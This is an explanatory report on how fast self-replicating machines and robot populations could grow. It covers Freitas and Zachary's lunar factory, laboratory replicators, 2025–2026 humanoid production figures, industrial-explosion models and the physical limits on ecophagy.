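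In Freitas and Zachary's design for a self-replicating lunar factory, five paving robots melt soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots dig a circular pit around the factory and bring the soil to a chemical plant, which extracts the useful elements. A fabrication section casts parts in metal and basalt and finishes them with lasers, and assembly robots turn the parts into machines. Some of these machines enlarge the factory at its edge. A canopy of solar cells covers the site and grows with it, and a central computer directs everything.

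Freitas and Zachary estimate that a complete description of the seed would take about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes. That looks modest today, since it fits on an ordinary memory card, but making the computer that reads it would be much harder.

The design shows that engineers could name every function a replicator needs and find a plausible process for most of them, but it does not show that the factory would work. The planners chose the 100 tons partly because NASA could foresee landing that much on the Moon, and chose the one-year copying time as a trial value. Freitas and Zachary call the component figures "only crude estimates". The team argued for closure of parts from general plausibility. To prove it, they would have needed a list of every screw, washer and spring in the seed, and a way to make each one.

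Later planners have proposed building up gradually. One scheme would land as little as 12 metric tons of equipment over about 20 years, with people operating the machines remotely at first. The factory would import what it could not make and raise its closure over time.

### How a replicating population grows

If every machine builds one copy in a time τ and every copy then does the same, the number after a time t is

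N = N₀ × 2^(t/τ)

where N₀ is the number at the start. This is discrete doubling, in which a half-built machine contributes nothing. One lunar seed that takes a year to set up and a year to copy itself would become 131,072 seeds after 18 years, with a combined output of about 13 million tons a year.

Freitas and Zachary also consider a faster case, in which all the machines work together on each new copy. Two machines finish a copy in half a year, three in a third of a year, and each new machine joins in at once. Growth is then close to a continuous exponential, with the population multiplying by about 2.7 each year instead of 2 and doubling in about eight months instead of twelve. They calculate an output of more than 4 billion tons a year after 18 years, roughly the world's industrial output when they wrote. Changing only how the machines share the work gives about 300 times the output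 of discrete doubling.

Space can slow growth long before materials run out. If machines fill the ground around them and stay put, only those at the edge have room to make copies. Freitas and Zachary cite a geometric argument that units packed on a flat surface can double only as many times as each unit has sides. Square units would stop doubling at 16 and hexagonal ones at 64. After that, the number grows with the square of time.

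For example, if the edge of a colony advances 100 metres a day from the centre of the invented city, the colony takes 178 days to cover the 1,000 square kilometres. Its doubling time lengthens as it grows. A colony that is 100 days old takes another 41 days to double in area, and one that is 1,000 days old takes another 414. Freitas and Zachary doubt that this limit would apply to a well-designed factory, since roads and conveyors could carry materials in and finished machines out. It also wouldn't apply to replicators that can walk or fly away, at least until they had spread everywhere.

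A shared resource such as sunlight produces a levelling-off instead. The usual description is the logistic curve, in which growth slows in proportion to how much of the resource is already in use:

growth rate = r × N × (1 − N/K)

where r is the growth rate without limits and K is the largest number that the resource can support. Take the earlier example of 100 replicators with a doubling time of 30 days, and suppose the resource can support 10,000. After 300 days there are about 9,100 replicators instead of 102,400. If the resource is a fixed pile that the machines use up, the number falls again once the pile is gone.

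Early counts are a poor guide to which growth law applies. After 60 days, the unlimited population in this example numbers 400 and the limited one 388, so an observer could not tell from the count whether the total was heading for ten thousand or ten million. A worst-case analyst therefore has to assume continued doubling unless there is a separate reason to expect a limit, such as a known supply of energy or a vitamin part whose makers would actually refuse to deliver it.

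### Laboratory replicators

In 1967, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse proposed that a self-replicating machine is less independent the more it needs from its surroundings. Taylor and Dorin explain in *More Recent Developments* that he used the word *Rahmen*, or frame, for everything the surroundings have to provide, including energy, information, tools and finished parts. Zuse began to build an assembly machine on these lines but gave it up in 1974.

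The geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger, later a mathematical physicist, published one of the first physical demonstrations of self-replication in 1957. They cut hooked wooden blocks that stayed separate when shaken in a tray. Once the tray contained a linked pair, shaking made other blocks link in the same arrangement. The Penroses supplied the blocks and the motion, and the process created only the links between blocks.

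In 2005 Hod Lipson's group at Cornell University built a robot from a stack of cubes, each containing a motor, electromagnets and the complete program. The stack bends over, sets its top cube on the table, and picks up more cubes one at a time to build a second stack. It cannot reach over another stack of its own height, so the new stack helps to finish itself. According to the trade magazine The Engineer, the cubes draw power through contacts in the table, and the experimenters have to supply new cubes. Lipson considers self-replication a matter of degree.

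The Cornell robot, made of four cubes, copied itself in about two and a half minutes. A worst-case estimate cannot use that as a doubling time, because the robot does not make its own cubes. Ten doublings would take 25 minutes and produce 1,024 robots, but somebody would first have to make and set out 4,092 more cubes.

Gregory Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins University gradually moved towards simpler parts. An early robot, from 2003, followed tracks and assembled a copy of itself from a few large Lego units. A later robot, which had no memory, put together seven subsystems. Matthew Moses, Chirikjian and colleagues then designed a set of standard modules from which a machine could assemble other machines, including one like itself. Smaller and simpler parts make a demonstration stronger because the machine does more of the assembly. The researchers still supplied the modules and motors,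 however.

RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer began developing at the University of Bath in 2005, prints parts for copies of itself, which people then assemble. An early model could print about half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. People supplied the plastic, motors, electronics and metal rods. RepRap is well ahead of the Cornell cubes in the share of its own parts it makes, but behind them in unaided assembly, so their ranking on closure depends on which is measured.

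In 2021 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston and colleagues reported replication in "xenobots", small clusters of frog cells that swim in a dish. As they move, they push loose cells into heaps, and a large enough heap develops into a new swimming cluster. Most lines died out after one or two generations, but a computer search found a C-shaped parent that extended this to four. The researchers supplied the loose cells, which already contained the chemistry and genes that are difficult to make. Xenobots are therefore poor evidence about whether machines made of metal and silicon could replicate.

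In 2022, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described robots that assemble lattices from small blocks that carry power and data. The same blocks can form part of a structure or part of another robot, so the robots could build more assemblers for a large job. The researchers supplied the blocks and motors, and they developed the planning for large groups in simulation.

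In 2025 a group at Columbia University, again including Lipson, introduced "robot metabolism". Its robots are made of magnetic bars that lengthen and shorten, and they can join into larger shapes and absorb bars from their surroundings or from other robots. One pyramid-shaped robot picked up an extra bar, used it like a walking stick and went downhill more than 66% faster. This is growth and repair rather than copying, and the researchers made every bar, but it suggests that a damaged fleet could recover some of its numbers by using its own wrecks for parts.

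Except for RepRap and the xenobots, these machines have almost no closure of parts. They assemble copies of themselves from supplied parts, as a robot would have done in the first stage of NASA's proposed programme. Later versions would have started from less and less finished material. Taylor and Dorin judged in 2020 that 3D printing could not yet make a complete robot unaided, including its electronics, motors and power source.

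*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-replication" for AI models that copy their own software onto other computers. This is a separate matter from physical self-replication because it makes no new hardware.

### Factories where robots help build robots

Two Chinese companies opened production lines for humanoid robots in September 2026, and one advertises its plant as a place where robots build robots. Freitas and Zachary report that the Japanese company FANUC had already announced a plant in 1980 where industrial robots would make other industrial robots with almost no human intervention. FANUC planned to start with 100 supervisory staff and, within five years, to quadruple output while only doubling the workforce.

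UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou began work on 12 September. Two of the company's own models, Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2, unstack, stack, load and carry goods there alongside human staff, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots* (2026). *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes final assembly as a mix of robotic arms, driverless vehicles, rotating worktables and manipulators that help with lifting. Every finished robot goes through more than four hours of tests. UBTECH and Siemens developed the software that schedules work and material deliveries.

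The humanoids at Liuzhou thus mostly move things, while other equipment and people assemble the robots. A robot that carries finished components to a workbench is closer to the robot with the fuse than to NASA's seed. The plant assembles and tests robots, but its closure would be low even without human workers, because chips, motors, battery cells and electricity come from other industries.

At the advertised speed of one robot every ten minutes, the line would make more than 52,000 a year if it never stopped. It would reach its stated capacity of 10,000 a year in about 208 eight-hour days. Orders may limit production more than either figure, since UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026.

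XPENG, an electric-car maker, started its humanoid robot production line on 8 September. Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026) reports the company's statement that more than 80% of the core manufacturing processes are automated. That figure measures how much of the core work on the line is done by machines. It does not measure closure, because it excludes the work of making the components, and even a fully automated line could buy all of them from suppliers.

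XPENG is automating production of its IRON robot but has not announced any plan to use IRON in that production. The first units will greet customers, guide visitors, carry small items and do inspections at the company's stores and industrial parks. Faisal (2026) reports in *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* that mass production will start in January 2027, on a line designed to finish a robot every two and a half minutes at full capacity. Making more IRON robots does not speed up the line unless some of them go to work on it or at its suppliers.

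Suppose, using invented figures, that final assembly accounts for a tenth of all the work that goes into a humanoid robot, including work in mines, chip plants and motor factories, and that humanoids do a fifth of the assembly work. They would then do 2% of the total. If they did all the assembly work, they would do 10%, and the other 90% would still depend on people and machines elsewhere.

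## Robot production today and models of robots building robots

Factories already make about 50 million non-humanoid robots each year, mainly drones and robot vacuum cleaners. Humanoid robots are rare by comparison, but their number is growing much faster. How long it would take to reach the populations in the coverage calculations depends on whether people keep building the robots or robots start building them.

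### What factories make now

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated the world's 2025 production of five kinds of robot.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
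| Wheeled robots | 33 million | about 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |

Denain and Rivière have the least confidence in the humanoid trend. Growing from a few hundred machines to a few thousand is much easier than growing from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can do little useful work. The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable, since customers already use them for inspection and security. Chinese makers have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90% on these robots, and their simplest models sell for about $1,600.

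If current trends continued, there would be about 75 million humanoids, 24 million four-legged robots, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots in the world in 2031. These look like totals built up over several years, since drone production would reach only about 73 million a year by then.

Drones and wheeled robots are already numerous enough to matter in a worst-case estimate. If drones last three years on average, which is an invented figure, nearly 40 million were in use at the end of 2025. Most of the wheeled robots, however, are vacuum cleaners, which can hardly hurt anyone. Humanoids are strong enough to injure people and are meant to work beside them, but there are still very few.

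### Humanoid output in late 2026

Nobody has an exact count of humanoid robots for 2026, and estimates of shipments in the first half of the year differ by more than a factor of two. The market researcher Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 worldwide (TechRepublic, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, and the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). A Chinese industry alliance put Chinese shipments alone at over 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*), and an industry report put them above 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*).

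Different definitions of "humanoid" probably explain much of the gap. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan counted 36,000 humanoids for the same six months, but EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) notes that this total included small, wheeled and pre-programmed models. Only 6,000 were full-size humanoids with AI control. The 6,000 may be the better number for assessing physical harm, since a child-sized robot that performs a fixed dance is less dangerous than a full-size one that navigates on its own.

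Counterpoint's series, which runs furthest into the year, shows more than 16,000 humanoids shipped from July to September and more than 38,000 since January, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). If the last quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. That is 3.4 times Epoch's figure for 2025 and implies a doubling time of about seven months, so growth has slowed little so far. Most of the third quarter's increase came from robots that serve consumers in parks, shops and other public places, where they work around people rather than in fenced-off factory cells.

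AgiBot, a Shanghai firm, shipped about 9,700 humanoids in the first half of the year, over 43% of Counterpoint's world total. The company told Global Times that it had built 20,000 altogether by September (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). The invented city has the same number of delivery robots, but AgiBot's customers are in many places and may not all run the same software.

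*Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that Tesla increased production of its humanoid, Optimus, from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. Managers wanted a line capable of more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year, and 20,000 a week was an eventual goal. The headline of TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids*, from October 2026, adds that Optimus production "ramps up to hit 20,000 robots a week", but that figure is a target, not output. Tesla's own update of 21 October calls the operation an "Early Ramp" and gives no production rate.

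Twenty thousand robots a week would be more than a million a year, about twenty times what the world is on course to ship in 2026. Tesla keeps most of the robots it builds now for testing, training and data collection. Those in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. Lambert also reports fragile hands, misaligned parts and suppliers who cannot maintain quality at volume.

### How fast ordinary factories could expand

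Denain and Rivière asked how quickly production could rise if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and money were no obstacle. They assumed people would still run the factories.

The first limit is the time it takes to build a factory. In China the fastest projects take six to nine months, and ten to twelve is more usual. Tesla's Shanghai car plant took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, although converting an existing car plant can take as little as six to ten months. The factories needed to make 10 million humanoids a year would be small relative to the world economy. They would cover about 110 million square feet, equal to some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and would take about 40,000 workers to build and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run.

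The second limit is the supply of parts, especially reducers. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so each large joint needs a reducer, a precise gearbox that reduces speed and increases force. The model humanoid in the study uses six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids. It also uses four cycloidal reducers, and the 2 million made each year would supply the same number of robots. Torque sensors would run short at 1.25 million humanoids a year and servo motors at about 4.5 million, while cameras and batteries would hardly limit production.

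The gearbox figure is a limit set by today's supply chain, and it will change. It assumes that every suitable reducer goes into a humanoid, which is too generous because makers of industrial arms use them too. But reducers can be made without the clean rooms that chips require, and Chinese firms are expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière consider a fourfold increase by 2030 a reasonable minimum, and a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if demand surged. Dexterous hands would reduce the number of robots that a given supply of reducers could support. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers followed, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers.

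Past surges in demand give some idea of how much production growth can accelerate. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. For Soviet tanks, the yearly multiplier rose from 1.32 to 1.91. American and European production of artillery shells went from no growth to 1.7-fold a year after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. American synthetic rubber production accelerated more than that, but still took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry.

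Denain and Rivière suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027 and estimate yearly production rates at the end of 2030. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would need unusual luck. Their central estimate for four-legged robots is 8 to 15 million a year. For drones, 100 to 200 million a year looks achievable, and 300 to 500 million is ambitious but physically possible.

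Market researchers expect much less because they do not assume a leap in what robots can do. IDC (2026) forecasts that humanoid shipments will pass 510,000 in 2030. The research firm Omdia, quoted by Fortune (2026), thinks they could pass a million a year by the early 2030s. EconoTimes also reports Elon Musk's much higher forecast of 100 million humanoids by 2031. His figure is higher than the simple extrapolation that Denain and Rivière call much more speculative than the other estimates.

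Factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need more than 16 years to build 165 million, enough to give the world 20 robots per 1,000 people, even if none wore out. Drones could reach that number in a year or two at the production rates Epoch considers achievable. A very large population of humanoids within a decade would require faster growth than this study forecasts. The study leaves out the most likely source of that growth, robots that help to build robots, which it predicts will become important only after a large number of capable robots are already at work.

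### Forethought's two methods

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, tries to estimate this effect. They call it a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods. They expect three stages. First, AI systems would direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots, following the factory model of replication instead of copying themselves one by one. Eventually, the machines would shrink to the molecular scale.

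The first method measures how quickly physical capital, meaning buildings and equipment, can produce its own value in new goods:

doubling time = value of the capital ÷ value it adds in a year

US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of capital, which gives a doubling time of about two years. (The note prints both sums in billions, which must be a mistake, and its summary table inverts the fraction, but neither error affects the result.) Human labour makes up roughly half of the costs, and the robots replacing it would also cost money, but Davidson and Hadshar judge that being able to run automated factories day and night would more than offset this. They also think that highly capable AI managers could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. These adjustments bring it to about a year or less.

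The unadjusted ratio is calculated as if new equipment sat idle until the whole stock had doubled, and it leaves out wear. These simplifications partly cancel. If each new machine started work at once, the same figures would give a doubling time of 17 months instead of 25. If a tenth of the equipment also wore out every year, the 17 months would become about 22. The adjustment for AI management has a larger effect than either simplification, and it is based on differences between ordinary and excellent firms today, not on any factory that an AI system has run.

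The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could earn the cost of building another. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and as well as the best workers might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to build, it would earn that in five months. But this cost assumes that the factory already exists. A fast-growing robot population would need new factories, and expanding quickly would cost extra, which raises the estimate to one to two years. Cheap AI labour in design and management might then halve it.

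Forethought is right to give this method less weight, because the answer depends on a wage and a price that would both change if robots became common. Damon Binder of the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving assumes that a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour employee, and calculates that it pays for itself in six weeks. Binder does not treat six weeks as a doubling time, because once there were hundreds of millions of robots, their labour would no longer be worth a human wage.

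The note's conclusion is also unclear. Both methods give about a year or less, but it closes by putting the real-world figure at "a few years, rather than months or decades". The safest reading is between one year and a few years. For comparison, the last doubling of the world's robots took six years, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years.

### Why growth might speed up

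In most industries, costs fall as producers gain experience, but a constant doubling time implies that robots never get cheaper to make. Forethought collects estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve. Most are between one and ten, and the estimate for the economy as a whole is three. If a robot takes half the effort to make, the robot population can grow twice as fast.

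Suppose that the first doubling takes a year and that the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after those take nine months. The sum 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … approaches six years, so on paper the population grows without limit as the six-year mark nears. Something must stop the process, but it is unclear how fast the population would be doubling by then.

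Davidson and Hadshar use the growth rates of living things to estimate that robot populations might eventually double in "days or weeks" at the fastest. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build anything else. Fruit flies have brains, and in ideal conditions a pair can become about 200 adults in eight days. Rats, which are stronger and cleverer, double in about six weeks. In the worked example, the robots' doubling time would fall to 46 days after nine doublings, close to that of rats.

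The analogy shows that physics allows a complex, mobile organism with a brain to multiply this quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about machines that people know how to design. A fly grows in fruit that already contains the sugars and proteins it needs, whereas a robot industry starts with ore and has to make its own motors and chips. The animals do not establish a firm upper limit either, because evolution was not a search for the fastest possible replicator. The learning curve is also uncertain, since Forethought found no trustworthy data for robots. It concedes that growth would slow if factories or infrastructure got cheaper more slowly than the robots did.

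Energy could also keep the doubling time from falling that far. A factory that runs on solar panels cannot double faster than its panels can generate the energy needed to make an equal number of new ones. Present panels take very roughly a year to do this, so an industry that doubled every few weeks would need better panels or another source of power.

### Binder's input-output model

The capital ratio in Forethought's first method covers only manufacturing, not the mines, power stations and roads that would have to grow along with the factories. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes them. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. The two studies are not fully independent, since Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and another researcher for suggesting their first method.

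Binder uses input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. They record what every industry buys from every other. The row for aluminium, for example, shows how much of it goes into aircraft, and the column shows how much electricity and ore go into making it. The US government's most recent detailed tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds.

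In an ordinary economy these tables cannot reveal a maximum growth rate, because one input, human labour, cannot come out of a factory. If robots replace the workers, every input becomes a product. Von Neumann worked out how fast such an economy could grow. In its simplest form, the calculation requires for every product that

yearly output = amount used up by all industries + replacements for worn-out equipment + g × equipment in use

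where g is the growth rate. The task is to find the mix of industries that satisfies all the equations with the largest possible g and leaves nothing over for people to consume.

A two-industry example with invented figures shows why the slow industries matter. Suppose each machine in a workshop builds one new machine a year, and each new machine starts building immediately. If nothing else were needed, the number of machines would double in about eight months. But if every 100 workshop machines need 60 more to generate their power, only 100 of every 160 machines build anything. Growth then falls from 100% to 62.5% a year, and doubling takes 13 months. The full calculation includes 402 such industries, and each affects the result according to how much equipment it ties up.

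Binder finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 American methods could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Robots and computer chips are such a small part of the total that making them ten times as expensive would hardly change the result. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes, and even if it consumed less, there would be no workers for the extra factories.

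In a separate 71-sector model, Binder found that if AGI arrived now, growth would start more slowly than this. Total production would take several years to double, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Electricity output would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. That is above Epoch's range for humanoids, but it also includes arms, vehicles and all other kinds of machines.

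While robots are scarce, their number can grow faster than the economy that makes them. Humanoids are now doubling about every seven months because their makers can draw on much larger industries for motors, chips and buildings. The one-year doubling time applies later, when there are so many robots that those industries have to grow as fast as the number of robots.

### Objections to the growth models

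Both models assume that machines can do all the physical work of industry, and neither gives a date for this. In August 2026, Binder judged that AI systems were still not close to AGI. He argues that robots will follow once AI reaches that point, because crude hardware is good enough if a capable mind controls it. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and amputees do farm work and welding with simple split hooks. Tesla's trouble with hands that break and parts that do not fit counts against this argument, at least for now. A remote manipulator in a nuclear laboratory can be costly and well maintained, while a robot that replaces a worker has to survive thousands of hours of hard use at the price of a car.

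Some economists expect far less from AI. One well-known analysis estimated that AI would add about 1% to American output over ten years. Binder replies that such estimates assume AI will get no better than it was in 2023. This is a fair objection, but it does not show that the high estimate is correct.

A more specific difficulty is the time needed to build factories. Let g₀ be the growth rate without delays and L the number of years before new capacity starts work. The actual growth rate g then satisfies

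g × e^(gL) = g₀

because the smaller economy of L years ago produced the equipment that enters service today. If output would double in 12 months without delays, a six-month delay makes it 16 months, a one-year delay 19 months and a two-year delay 24. Binder's "well under two years" is therefore consistent with Chinese construction times. With Western ones, applied to all new capital, the advantage over a simple two-year doubling disappears. Growth would still be very fast by historical standards.

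Binder argues that if some tasks resist automation, the workers freed from all the others could do them. If people were still needed for one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before labour ran short, and by then engineers would probably have automated the rest. The argument works well for tasks that most people can learn, such as threading a cable through a chassis, but less well if only a few hundred specialists or a single supplier can do the task. The task then limits production as a vitamin part does, and growth depends on the supply of specialists.

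Energy and raw materials slow growth in the model but do not stop it. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even much more expensive ore would make little difference. Cheap oil would run out after output had grown several-fold. An economy that used solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants instead of coal and gas would double in closer to two years than one, by Binder's estimate. These results all assume that production methods stay as they were in 2017. Binder considers the results cautious because those methods were designed around human workers, but they leave out the rising cost of extraction as the best deposits are used up.

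Owners might also spend the output on something other than growth. If they reinvested half of it, the doubling time would be 20 months. Binder thinks competition would push companies and countries to reinvest more than half.

The last objection is that governments could ban an automated economy. Binder replies that one could be built almost anywhere, so a ban in one country would send the profits to another. Even an agreement between the United States and China would require them to prevent every other country from acquiring the robots and AI systems. This may be right in the long run, but at present few countries make humanoids in large numbers. Smart Analytics Global finds that Chinese firms made more than 97% of those shipped in the first half of 2026, and a few kinds of gearbox limit how many anyone can build. While these conditions last, a small number of governments could slow growth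 considerably.

They may not want to, because the same growth produces military power. With a one-year doubling time, a country that starts two years ahead has four times the output of its rival. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have an advantage in such a race. Binder adds that governments have always needed their people as taxpayers and soldiers, and that full automation would remove both needs. A ruler who no longer depended on people's work would have one less reason not to use robots against them.

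### From one million robots to billions

The number of doublings between two populations is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. A population of 1 million robots would have to double 7.4 times to reach the 165 million that match the force-ratio rule, and 12.5 times to reach the 5.7 billion needed to put a robot within 100 metres of every point on land.

| Robots in the world | Doublings from 1 million | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years | First doubling in a year, then twice as fast after every three |
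|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 million | 7.4 | 7.4 years | 14.7 years | 4.8 years |
| 5.7 billion | 12.5 | 12.5 years | 25 years | 5.7 years |

These times run from the point when robots can do all the work of making robots, not from today. Humanoids are also still some way short of the starting population. Adding Epoch's figure for 2025 to the likely total for 2026 gives about 70,000 humanoids. If yearly shipments rose steadily to IDC's forecast for 2030, the total would pass a million during that year.

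An error in the starting number has a fairly small effect. If only 100,000 robots existed when the process began, it would need 3.3 more doublings. Changing the assumed doubling time changes every figure in proportion, so the dispute over one year or two affects a worst-case estimate more than the dispute over 19,000 or 40,000 humanoids.

The time left to react also depends on whether the doubling time stays constant or shrinks. With a constant doubling time of a year, the robot population takes five years to grow from 165 million to 5.7 billion. In the accelerating case it takes ten months, which is less time than most countries need to pass a law. A regulator who waits for the robot population to become alarming would have enough time to act in the first case but probably not in the second.

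Of the terms in the harm relation, the models estimate only the number of machines. Market concentration gives a rough idea of what share of them could go wrong together. If AgiBot kept its 43% of the market, it would make about 70 million of the 165 million robots, and a single faulty update might reach all 70 million.

Assuming each robot draws an average of 300 watts, three times the power of a human body, 165 million robots would need about 50 gigawatts. That is little more than 1% of the world's current average electricity use of roughly 3.5 terawatts. The 5.7 billion robots would need 1.7 terawatts, about half of current use, and ten billion would need 3 terawatts, nearly as much as the world uses now. Making the robots would take additional power.

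Electricity is therefore no obstacle to a population of hundreds of millions, but billions of robots would need a much larger supply. If world electricity output grew as fast as in Binder's model, the first doubling would add 3.5 terawatts in four years. Ten billion robots would use most of that, and would compete for it with the factories, mines and data centres that support them. The second doubling, two years later, would add twice as much. A worst-case analyst who accepts the growth models cannot assume that a shortage of electricity would keep the population below ten billion.

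Forethought also calculates a far higher upper limit on the number of robots, based on sunlight. The Earth receives about 200,000 terawatts of it. If robots were as efficient as human bodies and used 100 watts each, 5% of that sunlight could power 100 trillion of them. That is two robots for every three square metres of land, so lack of room to move would limit their number long before lack of sunlight did.

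## Physical limits on machines that consume the environment

Every robot in the growth models depends on mines, power stations and suppliers. Ecophagy scenarios assume machines that instead take both their materials and their energy from living things. Nobody has built such a machine, so the evidence consists of calculations from physics, a long dispute over whether such machines are chemically possible, and comparisons with organisms that already live this way.

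### Growth without limits

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) provides the standard calculation. It considers microscopic machines made mostly of diamond-like carbon. Living matter would be a good raw material for them because it contains both carbon and chemical energy. Ordinary rock has roughly a thousandth as much carbon and almost no usable energy.

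Freitas puts the carbon in living things at 1,100 billion tonnes. Carbon makes up about 23% of the human body, which he takes as typical of life, so the whole biosphere weighs about 5,000 billion tonnes. At most about 1,200 billion tonnes of that could become machines. The smallest machine he considers plausible has 70 million atoms, about as much matter as the smallest living cells, and weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. He estimates that it would need 100 seconds to copy itself. With continuous growth,

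mass of machines = starting mass × e^(t/τ)

where t is the time elapsed and τ the replication time. Going from one machine to 1,200 billion tonnes multiplies the mass by 7 × 10³², and the natural logarithm of that number is 76. The conversion therefore takes 76 replication times, or 7,600 seconds, which is a little over two hours.

The population multiplies by 2.7 in each of these 76 steps, as in the faster growth law for the lunar factory. If it instead doubled at each discrete step, it would need 109 steps, or about three hours. Starting with a million machines instead of one would save only 20 doublings, or about half an hour.

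### Distance, scarce elements and regrowth

Machines cannot eat plants they have not reached. Freitas assumes that they travel at about 10 metres per second, roughly the average wind speed, and gives the minimum time to cover the planet as

time = √(Earth's surface area ÷ number of release sites) ÷ speed

The formula gives 26 days for one site, which Freitas rounds to 30, and six hours for 10,000 evenly spaced sites. An accident in one laboratory would start at one site, so distance alone would lengthen the time from two hours to about a month. Someone releasing the machines deliberately could plan to start at thousands of sites at once, so a worst-case estimate for deliberate use cannot rely on distance to slow the spread.

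The machines might also run short of particular elements. Published designs for diamond-like machinery contain 4–8% sulphur, compared with 0.2% in the human body. A machine that had to collect its sulphur from the material it consumed would take 19 to 41 times as long to make each copy, or two to five days instead of three hours. Nitrogen, phosphorus and fluorine could also run short, but Freitas expects that designers could probably avoid most of the delay by using other elements.

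A machine that can digest every kind of living matter is much harder to design than one that digests a single material. Freitas thinks the greatest near-term danger might come from simple machines that consume one uniform material, such as tyre rubber or road asphalt. The world's road asphalt weighs about 30 billion tonnes, or 0.6% of his estimate of the biosphere's mass.

To consume the whole biosphere, machines would have to consume it faster than it regrows. Freitas estimates that living things could replace between 0.4% and 10% of the biosphere each year.

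### Waste heat

Machines that consume the environment would have plenty of fuel at first. Each square metre of land carries about 10 kg of living matter, which holds roughly ten times as much recoverable energy as the same area receives in a day of full sunshine. Burning the entire biosphere would use only 0.5% of the oxygen in the air. Heat is the tighter limit, because machines that build quickly also warm their surroundings quickly.

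A planet at a steady temperature radiates as much energy as it receives. Freitas writes this balance as

sunlight absorbed + heat from the machines = 4πR² × ε × σ × T⁴

where R is the Earth's radius, ε is how well its surface radiates (0.97 in his calculation), σ is a physical constant and T is the temperature in kelvin, which counts from absolute zero. Because T appears to the fourth power, a small rise in temperature lets a good deal more heat escape. Rearranging the balance gives the shortest time in which the machines can release a quantity of heat E without exceeding T:

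time = E ÷ (4πR² × ε × σ × T⁴ − sunlight absorbed)

Sunlight alone supplies 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts and keeps this simplified Earth at 281 K, or 8 °C. At 285 K it radiates 1.85 × 10¹⁷ watts, so the machines could release at most 10¹⁶ watts without warming it past that temperature. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts the heat from all human energy use at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. At their limit, the machines would release about 500 times as much.

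Freitas bases E on Drexler's estimate that building with carbon-rich materials releases about 100 megajoules (MJ) of heat per kilogram if nobody tries to save energy, which is about five times the energy in a kilogram of wood. He uses 5 × 10²³ joules for the last doubling, in which the machines convert the second half of the biosphere. Dividing by 10¹⁶ watts gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, the "20 months" in the paper's summary.

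Freitas chose the 4 °C ceiling because he thought climatologists would immediately notice a larger rise, not because physics prevents one. If the machines let the Earth reach 27 °C, the last doubling would take less than four months. At 100 °C, when the water in the material they consume boils, it would take about 12 days.

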